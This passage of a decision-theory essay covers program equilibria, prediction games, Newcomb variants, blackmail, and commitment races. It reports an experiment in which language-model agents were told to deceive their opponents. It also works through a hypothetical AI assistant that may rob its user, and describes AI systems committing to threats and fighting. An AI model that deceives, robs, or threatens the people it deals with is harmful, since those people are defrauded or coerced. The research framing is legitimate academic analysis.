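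Two FairBots answer the question that Dai's theory left open. Their moves depend on each other, although they have different code and neither runs the other. But this is logical dependence without logical control, because the people who wrote the programs weighed the options, not the programs themselves.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that comes closer to control, called CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". CIMCIC looks for a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and cooperates if it finds one. The ε program either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC, so the statement is easy to prove from the ε program's code, without Löb's theorem. Like Nesov's agent, CIMCIC acts on a consequence of its own output.

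But CIMCIC checks the consequences of only one of its moves, cooperating. CooperateBot always cooperates, so CIMCIC can prove that if it cooperates, CooperateBot does too. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and misses the extra point it would get by defecting. To use logical control properly, an agent has to compare the consequences of cooperating with those of defecting, as Slepnev's proof-search agent tries to do.

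Suppose an agent that makes this comparison plays against the ε program. The ε program is certain to cooperate if the agent cooperates, and cooperates with probability ε if the agent defects. The difference, 1 − ε, is above Yudkowsky's threshold of 1/5 when ε is less than 4/5, so the agent should then cooperate.

The equilibrium calculation has the same limit. The programmer and the agent do the same arithmetic about different choices. The programmer is choosing which code the opponent will read, and a causal theorist can accept that this choice has effects. The agent is working out what its code returns after the opponent has already read that code. Program games show that a programmer has good reason to write an agent that reasons this way, but not that the causal theorist is wrong about the choice the agent then faces.

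### Language models that read and write programs

For decades, people wrote these programs by hand and mostly studied them on paper. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models both read and wrote the programs.

In the reading test, 12 models read the code of 239 programs from a library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code, 88.0% when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the class names, and 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Weaker models improved a great deal when prompted to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. The models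 had more difficulty predicting programs that made random choices.

These results suggest that a model can often predict what a program will do without relying on helpful names. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so later ones may well do better. But the test doesn't involve mutual prediction, because the opponent that always cooperates never reads another player's code.

For the writing test, the researchers paired agents that all used the same model, Kimi K2. They told some agents simply to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped. In each of ten rounds, both agents wrote a new program, and the two programs then received each other's code and played ten turns of a game. After the first round, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and the results so far before writing. The researchers ran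 all ten rounds ten times for each pairing.

The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's color.

In both games, the programs used the opponent's code most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other between rounds. A separate model, GPT-4o, judged that only 9.9% of the programs from the later rounds showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. But the programs themselves mostly responded to the opponent's past moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler over time, and the agents settled on variants of tit for tat.

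Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate how a mixed population of these agents would evolve. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximized their payoff took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population made up entirely of either the non-deceptive agents or the deceptive agents was stable.

In this experiment, the language model is in the programmer's position, since it chooses code for an opponent to read. The experiment is also weak evidence about the one-shot game that FairBot was designed for. Over ten turns, tit for tat can reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code, so the agents had little need for a program like FairBot. Tit for tat would not work in a one-shot version, but a model that wrote FairBot there might only be repeating what it had read in training.

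## When one player can compute the other's move

FairBot and similar programs play on equal terms because each can read the other's code. Often, though, one player can work out much more about its opponent than the opponent can about it. In 2009 Nesov, Dai and Yudkowsky discussed cases where the more predictable player, rather than the better predictor, has control.

### Private knowledge breaks the link

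As the spaceship example showed, you control a perfect simulation of your mind only while you both receive the same observations. News from outside doesn't necessarily end that control. In a comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Nesov supposes that a year-old report reaches the ship and that you read the same report at the same moment, so you and the simulation still match after learning what it says.

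The link breaks when each of you learns something the other doesn't, even if it is irrelevant. Suppose you play the twin Prisoner's Dilemma against the simulation, and just before choosing, you notice rain and the simulation notices a comet. If you perform surgery only on your algorithm's output for the input you received, you change what it returns on "rain". The simulation's move is the output on "comet", which is a different node, so you hold it fixed and defect for the extra point. The simulation reasons the same way, so you each get 1 instead of 5.

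Players who choose whole policies avoid this by choosing to cooperate whatever they observe. But a policy in this sense covers only what a player observes, and a player can also gain private knowledge by calculating, without observing anything new.

### Dai's stronger player

Dai raised this problem in the same discussion. Two agents that reason similarly but are not exact copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. If the second player updates on what it sees, its choice can no longer affect the first move, and it gains a point by defecting. Dai's updateless agent doesn't update on observations, so it can still choose the policy of answering cooperation with cooperation, and that choice still affects what the first player does.

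If the second player has enough computing power to run the first player's program to the end, it can compute the first player's move without seeing it. It then gives that move probability 1 whatever it supposes about its own output, so it no longer treats the first player's move as depending on its own. Defecting is therefore worth one point more than cooperating, whichever move it has computed. The first player expects this and defects too, so each gets 1, whereas the second player might have got 5 with less computing power.

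An agent following Dai's theory can still do worse because of what it calculates, though not because of what it observes. Its mathematical intuition subroutine estimates what would follow from each output. If the subroutine is built to be as accurate as possible, it will run the full simulation whenever it can. Dai saw that a less accurate subroutine might earn the agent more. But the theory takes the subroutine as given and lets the agent choose only its own output, so the agent can't choose to calculate less.

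Nesov replied that if the first player's move depends on the second's, a simulation can only return a rule that gives the first player's move for each move the second might make, not a plain "cooperate". Dai answered that a stronger player can keep the simulation going until the first player runs out of time and has to print something. Nesov thought this was a poor use of the extra power, since one can prove general facts about a program without running it, even if it would run forever. He asked why the second player would do something that leads to mutual defection, but in Dai's formulation it has no choice.

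A later participant in the discussion asked how the first player could foresee any of this, since it can't simulate its stronger opponent. It would have to reason generally that any player of this type that can compute its opponent's move will do so, find that the move doesn't depend on its own, and defect. The participant found it odd that the result depended on computing power.

Nesov described what a sensible player would do but didn't provide a rule that makes an agent do it. "Never simulate your opponent" would be a bad rule because, as Dai pointed out, simulation is clearly right in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who knows the other's move can always beat it. A good rule would have to let the agent tell the two games apart before it knew the simulation's result. Dai had no such rule and added the case to a "pile of unsolved problems".

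### Agent simulates predictor

The same trouble arises in Newcomb's problem if the chooser is more powerful than the predictor. Drescher described such a version, and Slepnev posted a formal one in 2011, called "agent simulates predictor". The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, without running the agent. The agent follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the predictor in full.

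The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether Box B is full. Either way, the agent treats the contents as fixed whichever choice it considers, so taking both boxes adds $1,000, and it takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anyone, so it leaves Box B empty. When the agent runs its simulation, it sees that the predictor has correctly predicted it will take both boxes. It leaves with $1,000, while an agent that the predictor could tell would take only Box B would have received $1 million.

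Slepnev's formal model has two proof searchers, a predictor and an agent. One has more computing power, so it can check much longer proofs. The other has stronger axioms, which can prove that everything the first one proves is true, as set theory can for Peano arithmetic. The predictor fills Box B if it proves that the agent takes one box. The agent looks for a proof that some action earns $1,001,000, then for a proof that some action earns $1,000,000, and so on down, and takes the action from the first proof it finds. The outcome depends on which player has more computing power and which has stronger axioms.

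| Agent | Predictor | What the agent does | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong axioms, short search | Weak axioms, long search | Takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| Weak axioms, long search | Strong axioms, short search | Takes both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first row, the agent can't work through the predictor's long search, but it can prove in a few lines that the predictor will be right. This is because the search is long enough to cover a complete record of the agent's run, and the predictor's axioms prove only true statements. The agent therefore proves that taking one box earns $1 million, and takes one box.

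In the second row, the agent can work through the predictor's whole run, so it can prove what is in the box. If Box B is full, it can prove that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000. If Box B is empty, it can prove that taking both earns $1,000, and it finds no proof of anything better. The agent takes both boxes either way. The predictor can prove this quickly, so it leaves Box B empty.

The second agent takes both boxes because it has already worked out the prediction. It also has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so perhaps it shouldn't rely on the prediction matching its choice, but that doubt isn't why it takes both boxes. The agent in the first row keeps its control because it knows that the prediction will be correct without knowing what the prediction is.

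A reader suggested a repair in which the agent proves that acting on any proof longer than a certain length earns only $1,000, and then acts on a shorter one. The reply was that agents built on existing versions of the theory could find such a proof but couldn't respond to it. The agent loses by acting on the long proof, not by finding it, and nobody had written an agent that would notice this and ignore the long proof.

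In a related puzzle, the limited predictor problem, the predictor runs the agent for a fixed number of steps and assumes the agent will take both boxes if it hasn't finished by then. An agent that deliberates for too long therefore loses the million, even if it would eventually have taken one box.

### The human who writes 9

Soares and Fallenstein use another of Slepnev's examples, in which the weaker player does better than the stronger one. A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent follows the proof-based version of updateless decision theory and can simulate the human completely.

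The human doesn't know much about the theory but has heard that agents of this kind are excellent predictors. The human reasons that if they write 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, so they write 9. The agent simulates the human and finds that they will write 9. It can now prove that writing 1 earns $1 and that any other number earns nothing, since 0 earns $0 and anything from 2 to 10 takes the total over the limit. It writes 1, and the human leaves with $9.

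Against an agent that responds this way, the human gets $5 by writing 5 and $7 by writing 7. The human's best number is 9 rather than 10, because if the human writes 10, the agent gets nothing whatever it writes, so it has no reason to write the 0 that the human needs.

Soares and Fallenstein say that the human seems to hold an "epistemic high ground", and they find it unsatisfactory that better prediction should harm an agent. Nesov's stricter condition for control explains the outcome. Under this condition, a player controls another's move to the extent that its own choice is guided by how that move depends on it. Because the human knows it is predictable, it can consider how the agent would respond to each number and pick accordingly. The agent knows everything about the human but can't control the human's number, which would be 9 whichever number the agent supposed itself to write.

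A reader objected that the agent should do better, because people would be less likely to write 9 against an agent known for always writing 5. The reply was that an ideal theory ought to reason this way, but that the proof-based agent provably writes 1, and that the hard part is expressing the philosophy mathematically. Writing 5 against a 9 earns nothing, so always writing 5 helps only if the human's number depends on how agents like this one behave. The human in the example relies on a vague memory of such agents. That memory might be different if they all wrote 5, but a single agent that has already computed the 9 has no proof of this.

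### When prediction hurts the predictor

Game theorists call a player in the human's position a Stackelberg leader, meaning one who commits to a move that the other player sees before responding. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied games where one player can pay to simulate the other and learn its exact move. They proved that if the cost of simulating is negative, because somebody subsidizes it, the simulator always simulates and the simulated player becomes the leader.

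This can leave the simulator worse off. In one of their games, the simulator chooses Up or Down and the simulated player chooses Left or Right. The simulator's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the simulated player does better with Left whatever the simulator does, so the simulator chooses Down. The simulator gets 2 and the simulated player gets 1. If the simulated player knows that the simulator will compute its move and respond to it, Left leads to Down and earns it 1, while Right leads to Up and earns it 2, so it chooses Right. The simulator then gets only 1. The old outcome remains possible but fragile if simulation is free, and disappears if simulation is subsidized.

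In other games, prediction helps the simulator. Suppose two players each pick a whole number from 1 to *N*. If the numbers match, the simulated player pays the simulator 1, and otherwise the simulator pays. The simulator can predict the other player's number and match it, so it wins every time. Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation never hurts the simulator in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss.

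Being predictable can also help both players. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and may hire an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant is honest, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it is crooked, Bobble takes $150,000, including all of Alice's savings. If Alice can't simulate the assistant, she expects to be robbed and doesn't hire it. Bobble then shares some of its code, which lets Alice simulate the assistant for $7,000 and find out what it will do.

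In one equilibrium, the assistant, Bobble, is dishonest 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it. Trusting it without simulating gives her an expected 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250. Simulating costs $7,000 and gives her 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, which is also $16,250. Bobble gets $25,000 from honesty and the same on average from dishonesty, since one time in six Alice trusts it and it gets $150,000. Both do better than if Alice had walked away.

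That result relies on Alice learning exactly what the assistant will do, including the outcome of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) drops this assumption. Suppose Alice can learn only how likely the assistant is to be crooked. She should hire it if the chance is at most 20%, the point where her expected gain (0.8 × $25,000) equals her expected loss (0.2 × $100,000). Bobble earns more by raising the chance up to that limit, so it never chooses less than 20%. But at 20% Alice gains nothing by hiring the assistant, so she has no reason to spend $7,000 on the simulation. The simulated player's advantage as leader is so large that the other player won't take part.

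These results confirm that being simulated can amount to moving first. They don't show how an agent can recognize when it is in that position, because under the rules of these games, the simulator learns the move and then responds. Dai's two players have no such rule, so each has to work out which of them is the leader.

### The submission game

Dai's other 2009 case shows how much depends on this. You submit an AI to play among Omega's two timeless AIs, one whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is staples. Neither of Omega's AIs can change its own program. Omega shows them your AI's code, then picks two of the three players at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing which opponent they face. As before, Omega's AIs cooperate because their expected payoff is 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so a causal AI gets 6 against them, while a timeless one would get 5.

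You should apparently submit the causal AI even if you follow timeless decision theory. Omega hands your code to the other players, so your choice of code has ordinary causal effects, which both causal and timeless decision theory count. Dai went further, concluding that you would stop following timeless decision theory if you had to play the game yourself and could rewrite yourself first. Yudkowsky had claimed that an agent following his theory would have no reason to change it, at least in problems where the payoff depends only on what the agent decides.

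Yudkowsky initially replied that this problem falls outside that class. Omega's AIs respond both to your AI's decision and to how that decision depends on theirs.

He also questioned whether Omega's AIs would respond as Dai assumed. They could defect whenever somebody submits a causal AI. Your causal AI would then get 1, so you would submit a timeless one and get 5. If you submitted the causal AI anyway, Omega's AIs would each get 1 instead of the 2.5 they could have expected, but they would never take this loss if the policy deterred you. Dai accepted that the game has at least two equilibria and asked how anyone could choose between them.

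His third reply was that the causal AI is a "red herring", because the real decision to defect is yours, and you make it when you submit the program. Dai tried to remove the programmer's influence by having Omega build its AIs afterwards, with fixed beliefs that include your AI's code but don't mention you. Yudkowsky answered that they might infer that somebody like you exists.

They also disagreed about whether a timeless agent needs to rewrite itself as a causal one. Yudkowsky thought that any reason to do so would equally be a reason just to defect, so the rewriting should be unnecessary. Dai said that the rewriting is a disguise, since Omega's AIs see only the finished code and can't tell an agent that rewrote itself from one that followed causal decision theory all along. If most entrants are known to have been causal from the start, a threat to punish those who rewrite themselves isn't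 credible. Nesov pointed out that the more agents might adopt this disguise, the more others will suspect any agent that looks causal. He called the appearance of having moved first "a limited resource".

These replies have some force against a programmer who picks an entry because of how other players will respond to it, but much less against an accident. A commenter imagined two universes full of timeless agents who play the Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing whom they face. In one universe a timeless agent called Alice is born, and in the other a mutation makes a child called Bob a causal agent. Deterrence could not have prevented the mutation, because nobody chose it.

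With the payoffs used here, if Bobs make up a share *d* of the population, a Bob gets 6(1 − *d*) + *d* on average and an Alice gets 5(1 − *d*), so a Bob is always one point ahead. The timeless agents keep cooperating until four in five of the population are Bobs. The commenter asked what would stop evolution from producing more and more Bobs.

### What it means to move first

In ordinary game theory, a player who moves later can respond to an earlier move, so one works backward from the last move to the first. Timeless agents can't rely on this order, because one may treat another player's move yesterday as following from its own decision today. Dai therefore proposed ordering the moves by who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B, or can analyze B's program by reliable shortcuts, and B can't do the same to A, then B moves first, regardless of when each player acts. B can treat A's decision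 as a response to its own, while A has to take B's decision as given.

This fits the number game, where the human moves first, and the second row of Slepnev's model, where the predictor moves first. Yudkowsky replied that moving second always seemed to be a disadvantage, which would mean A should want to be weaker. But A can always leave some of its computing power unused, and Yudkowsky held that a rational agent should never regret having more power or knowledge, and that if it does, something is wrong with its decision theory.

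Others in the discussion pointed out that moving second is often better. A general wants to know the enemy's plan, and a buyer and seller who are both unsure of the market price may each want the other to name a figure first. Dai agreed and added rock-paper-scissors as another example. Yudkowsky suggested that a player who wins at rock-paper-scissors by predicting the opponent's move might still count as moving first, because that player adopts a rule ("rock if you play scissors" and so on) and the opponent then has to play against it. One reply was that the opponent could base its move on a vast number of digits of π, which it can compute and the other player can't. The other player then can't use the rule, because it can't work out which move to respond to.

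Two players with equal computing power can each prevent the other from computing their move before choosing a response. One participant imagined a rock-paper-scissors tournament in which each program sees the other's code, has exactly 100 million steps, and can't use random numbers. One proposed strategy is to start with an arbitrary number, apply a standard scrambling function repeatedly until the steps have almost run out, and turn the result into a move. Nobody knows a shortcut for repeating the function, so an opponent with the same number of steps can't finish the calculation and still have time to respond.

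Yudkowsky thought computing power was the wrong thing to look at. Timeless decision theory needs little computing power in simple games, because the agent supposes an output for the shared computation instead of simulating an opponent who is simulating it. He saw the question of who moves first as a dispute over what depends on what. Since both players want to move first, he inferred that neither will, and that no fixed order holds for every game. He also warned against assuming that the other player's response is fixed. "If I do X, they'll do Y" is useful only if they are disposed to do Y, and they may choose a different disposition. That possibility leads to threats and races to commit.

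Yudkowsky is right that computing power alone can't define the order of moves, since in Slepnev's model the result also depends on whose axioms are stronger. Dai's idea still works if "can simulate" is replaced with "has worked out the other's move before settling its own". Under that definition, an agent moves second when it treats the move it has calculated as fixed, and it could avoid this by choosing its policy before it calculates.

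### How much to leave unlearned

Some settings fix the order in advance. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested a learning agent of a kind that plans for the worst case its beliefs allow. In a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent picks a probability *p* of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy α reads that policy. The predictor then predicts one-boxing with probability

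*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

A perfect predictor predicts one-boxing with probability *p*, and a predictor with accuracy 0.5 guesses at random. Taking one box is the best policy when the accuracy α is above 0.55, and taking both is best below that. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold when the sure prize is a tenth of the large one. The agent consistently found the best policy. But the predictor reads the policy, so the setup requires the policy to come before the prediction, and the agent can never compute the prediction before choosing.

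For an agent that does have this chance, a natural remedy is to choose its policy from an earlier state in which it knows less. Demski and others explored this with logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. A logical inductor works like a betting market in which simple programs trade on the statements. The prices serve as probabilities and become more reliable the longer the market runs. An agent can choose its policy using early prices, then carry it out using later ones.

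This solves "agent simulates predictor". At the early stage, the market hasn't yet computed the predictor's move, but it may have learned that the predictor is usually right, even if the predictor reasons in a stronger logic. At those prices, the policy of taking one box is worth about $1 million, so the agent adopts it and keeps to it. An agent that searches for proofs can't do this, because stopping its search early leaves it knowing less about the predictor without giving it any trust in axioms stronger than its own.

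It is hard to choose the stage at which the agent should consult the market. If it does so too early, the prices are close to noise and its policy will be poor. If it waits too long, the market has already computed the other player's move, and the agent is again moving second. No general rule identifies the stage at which the agent knows enough but not too much, and the right stage may differ between opponents.

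If the agent learns everything before deciding what to ignore, that decision depends on what it has learned. Suppose the agent in the number game has computed that the human writes 9. It gets $1 if it uses this result and writes 1, but nothing if it ignores the result and writes 5, so given what it now knows, ignoring the calculation is a mistake. An agent that doesn't want its decision to depend on what it learns has to commit itself before it calculates, and accept that it will sometimes give a worse response to the opponent it actually meets.

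Committing early is dangerous too, because the agent may not yet have thought of something important. An updateless agent judges policies by its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything, and a prior can't cover a possibility the agent has never conceived of. *Open-minded updatelessness* lets the agent form a new prior when it becomes aware of such a possibility, then choose the best policy by that prior. Ordinary learning, by contrast, only shifts probability between possibilities the agent has already conceived of.

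The open-minded agent isn't bound by its early ignorance, but other players can influence it by bringing up new possibilities, chosen for the policy the agent will then adopt. *Open-minded updatelessness* defines one condition that requires an agent's policy to be the best according to its prior, and another that rules out this kind of exploitation. It shows that when awareness can grow, no agent can satisfy both conditions in every decision problem.

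## Threats, refusals and races to commit

In the number game, the human who wrote 9 took most of the money without threatening anyone. A player who can also do damage can profit from being predictable in another way, by making the other player expect damage if it refuses to pay.

### Threats, trades and warnings

A threat is a declaration that you will harm someone unless they do what you want, when you would otherwise have no reason to harm them. In a trade, you offer them a benefit instead. In a warning, you tell them about a harm that will follow from what they do, but that nobody has arranged to influence them. "Pay me or I'll break your window" is a threat, and "I'll mend your window for $50" is a trade. "I'll cut that branch on Sunday if you haven't" is a warning if the neighbor who says it wants the branch gone anyway.

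In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) modelled a threat as a game in which the victim resists or complies, and the threatener then accepts or punishes that choice. Threats are hard to believe because punishing the victim usually leaves the threatener worse off. Once the victim has resisted, a threatener who will never meet them again has nothing to gain by punishing them.

Nesov (2010), in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, distinguished blackmail from trade by comparing each with a default, which is roughly what happens if the other agent does nothing. A blackmailer leaves you with two options that are both worse for you than the default, while a trade offers you options that are better than it. Without a default for comparison, someone who refrains from blowing up your car seems to be doing you a favor. But the default is no longer available once somebody has threatened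 you, so you can't identify a threat from the remaining options alone.

The default can also be unclear. One of Nesov's readers imagined a bystander who will save a child drowning in a pond only if paid $1,000. Doing nothing would leave the child to drown, yet the demand feels like blackmail, perhaps because we expect people to save drowning children. Another reader suggested asking what the other player would do if it thought you didn't respond to incentives. A bystander who would save the child anyway is blackmailing you, and one who would walk past is offering a trade. The same reader noted that this test would give people a reason to make themselves crueler so that their threats would pass for offers.

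Nesov suspected that "blackmail" is just our name for situations where we already sense that we shouldn't cooperate. If so, "don't give in to blackmail" is empty advice, because the hard part is deciding what counts as blackmail. A reply in the discussion came closer to a usable test, which is that you want a trader to pick you but a threatener to pick somebody else. Like logical control, this test concerns how other players' behavior depends on your policy.

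### The argument for refusing

Yudkowsky applied this idea in 2009, in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Giving in to threats gives others a reason to make them, so you should respond only to offers that you want others to have a reason to make. If someone resolved to destroy the universe unless you paid a ransom, you would refuse and die with them. But you would accept an offer to trade silver for gold at a rate that benefits you both.

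The argument has three steps:

1. The threatener predicts whether you would pay, and threatens you only if it expects you to.
2. Its prediction depends on your policy.
3. By adopting a policy of refusing, you therefore settle the prediction, and you receive no threat.

Suppose a threatener demands 4 points, and carrying out the threat would make you lose 8 points and the threatener lose 1. It always threatens people who would give in. It has a probability *t* of threatening someone who would refuse, and it carries out the threat when they do. You lose 4 points by giving in and an average of 8*t* by refusing, so refusing is better only if *t* is below 0.5. This threshold is the demand divided by the harm to you, so smaller demands are harder to refuse. If the threatener demanded only 1 point, refusing would be better only if *t* were below 0.125.

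How often refusers receive threats depends on what the threatener can tell about them. The threatener gains 4 if the target pays and loses 1 if the target refuses, so a threat is worth making whenever the chance of payment is above one in five. A threatener who can't tell payers from refusers will threaten everybody if more than a fifth of all targets pay. Refusers would then receive threats because other people pay, and each would lose 8 by refusing.

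Even a fairly good predictor may threaten everybody. Suppose half of all targets pay, and the threatener correctly predicts 70% of the payers and 70% of the refusers. Of those it expects to refuse, 30% will pay, so threatening them earns 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 on average. The threatener has a reason to spare them only if its accuracy is above 80%.

The table assumes that half of all targets pay. "Committed" threateners threaten everyone they meet and always carry out the threat.

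| Threateners | *t* | Payer loses | Refuser loses | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict correctly | 0 | 4 | 0 | Refuse |
| Predict correctly 90% of the time | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 | Refuse |
| Predict correctly 70% of the time | 1 | 4 | 8 | Pay |
| 30% committed, the rest always correct | 0.3 | 4 | 2.4 | Refuse |
| 60% committed, the rest always correct | 0.6 | 4 | 4.8 | Pay |

Refusing is therefore the better policy only if threateners predict accurately and act on their predictions, and if few of them have committed to threatening regardless of what they predict.

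Once a threat has arrived, a player loses 4 by paying and 8 by refusing. A player who refuses accepts the larger loss because the same policy prevents threats in other cases, much as Dai's agent hands over $100 in counterfactual mugging. Nesov's "current guess" in the comments was that you are being blackmailed when you wish the situation weren't happening, and that the right response is whatever makes the situation as improbable as possible.

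A refuser who receives a threat can also infer that the threatener either made a mistake or committed itself to the threat regardless of how it predicted the refuser would respond. If most threats to refusers come from committed threateners, refusing this one prevents nothing. But every threatener wants its victims to believe that, and a refuser who gives in whenever a threatener seems committed gives threateners a reason to seem committed.

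### The threatener's version of the argument

A threatener can reason in the same way. Suppose it expects the target to predict whether it would carry out a threat, and to give in if the prediction is yes. The threatener can determine that prediction by adopting a policy of threatening everyone and always punishing refusal. The target then gives in, so the threatener avoids the loss it would suffer from punishing.

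One of Nesov's readers objected to the "current guess" on the grounds that someone who demands money and threatens to set off nuclear weapons is also committing to a terrible outcome to make it less likely. Nesov answered that the victim can change only how probable the alternatives are, while the blackmailer can also change how good they are by deciding not to blackmail. The reader asked for a worked example, but Nesov didn't provide one.

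The table shows what happens when each player adopts a policy, with the threatener's payoff first.

| | Target pays | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatens everyone** | 4, −4 | −1, −8 |
| **Threatens only those it expects to pay** | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |

This game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. Either the threatener threatens everyone and the target pays, or the threatener is selective and the target refuses. Both players can appeal to logical control, because each can regard the other's policy as a response to its own.

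The refuser has a small advantage. If the target's policy is fixed, threatening everyone never earns more than threatening only payers, and it earns less if the target refuses. So a threatener has no reason to threaten everyone unless it expects this to change the target's policy. But refusing is strictly better than paying against a selective threatener, even if the threatener's policy is fixed. This is a reason to expect refusal to do well, but it doesn't help against a threatener that has already committed to threatening everyone.

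### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare, which means driving on, or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version with these payoffs:

| | Other driver dares | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Exact twins should swerve, because they get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if both dare. Logical control gives a clear answer for them, as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

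It gives no clear answer for two different programs that predict each other. One program might reason that if it dares, the other will foresee this and swerve, so daring earns 5. If it swerves, the other will foresee that and dare, so swerving earns only 1, and it therefore dares. But the other program can reason the same way, in which case both dare and get −9. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, requiring the predictions to be accurate doesn't settle the outcome.

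Choosing between equilibria is a general problem. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, call it important and understudied. They point out that if each player acts on an equilibrium slightly better for itself, the combined result may not be an equilibrium and may be bad for everyone.

A driver in a game of Chicken can try to make the other driver swerve by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in full view. Yudkowsky used this example in 2009 to argue that deciding second in the logical order is a disadvantage. An opponent who can count on you to respond can "always toss their steering wheel out the window and get away with it". But both drivers want to decide first, and his theory doesn't determine which of them does.

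Someone in the discussion suggested that the players might randomize. With these payoffs, each would be indifferent between the two moves if the other dared one time in six. They would then crash once in every 36 games and average about 2.67 each, less than the 3 they would each get if both swerved.

Yudkowsky thought that a player might get away with throwing out the steering wheel if it did so for a crazy reason that a careful reasoner wouldn't share. Its choice would be independent of what similar opponents decided only if it had such a reason. He suspected that evolved minds might manage this, but considered it far too dangerous to try.

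### Racing to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) generalized the steering-wheel example to agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, ignoring how their options came about. Such agents are "bullies", because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other.

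"First" here refers to the order of an agent's own thinking, not to clock time. Each agent gradually learns about the other while making its own choices, and it gives way to whatever commitments it has learned of so far. An agent can avoid giving way by committing before it has thought much about the other. It therefore has a reason to commit early, even though both would do better if both thought for longer. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once.

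Two agents can also make commitments without knowing about each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies heavily, but they define bullying differently. One considers the Nash bargaining solution fair, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, they end up locked into war.

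These standards can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose two agents are dividing $100, and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first $66.67 and the second $33.33, which is two-thirds of the most that each could use. If each agent insists on the standard that favors it, their demands total $116.67, and each regards the other as the bully.

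Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make such foolish commitments, because the incentive to commit early pushes them to do so before they are wise enough to see the danger. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but this may not hold for AI systems. People can seldom bind themselves for life, while an AI system might do so by changing a few lines of code. A friend of Kokotajlo's threatened, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Kokotajlo remarks that this could have gone very badly if she had been able to commit to it. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but thinks the stakes justify more work on them.

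### Are some agents immune?

Some writers think that an agent who understands logical control well enough can lose a commitment race only by bad luck. Udell, for example, argued that a program could beat Yudkowsky only "by accident", by rewriting itself before it understood why this was useful.

A common proposal is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones often enough that the other player gains nothing by making them. Suppose two players are dividing 10 points and you think 5 each is fair. If the other player demands 6, you accept 80% of the time. It gets 4.8 on average, so it would have done better to ask for 5.

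DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, objects that you aren't guaranteed to determine the other player's response. The fair policy prevents conflict if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other player chooses its own policy in response to yours. DiGiovanni doubts that either condition holds.

Agents that accept the same decision theory may still model a bargaining problem differently or approximate the theory in different ways, like the two approximations that defect against each other in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. There is also no single best method of bargaining, because the best method depends on whom you expect to meet. You refuse to adapt your policy to the other player's demands because you don't want it to exploit you, and it may refuse to adapt to yours for the same reason.

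Updatelessness doesn't remove the problem. An updateless agent avoids acting on information that would weaken its bargaining position, including knowledge of the other side's demand. If both agents ignore each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken simultaneously. With the payoffs above, a driver who treats the other's move as independent should dare if it is more than five-sixths sure that the other will swerve. At 90% confidence, the expected payoff is 3.6 for daring and 2.8 for swerving. Two updateless agents with different priors could each be 90% confident that the other will swerve, in which case both would dare and crash.

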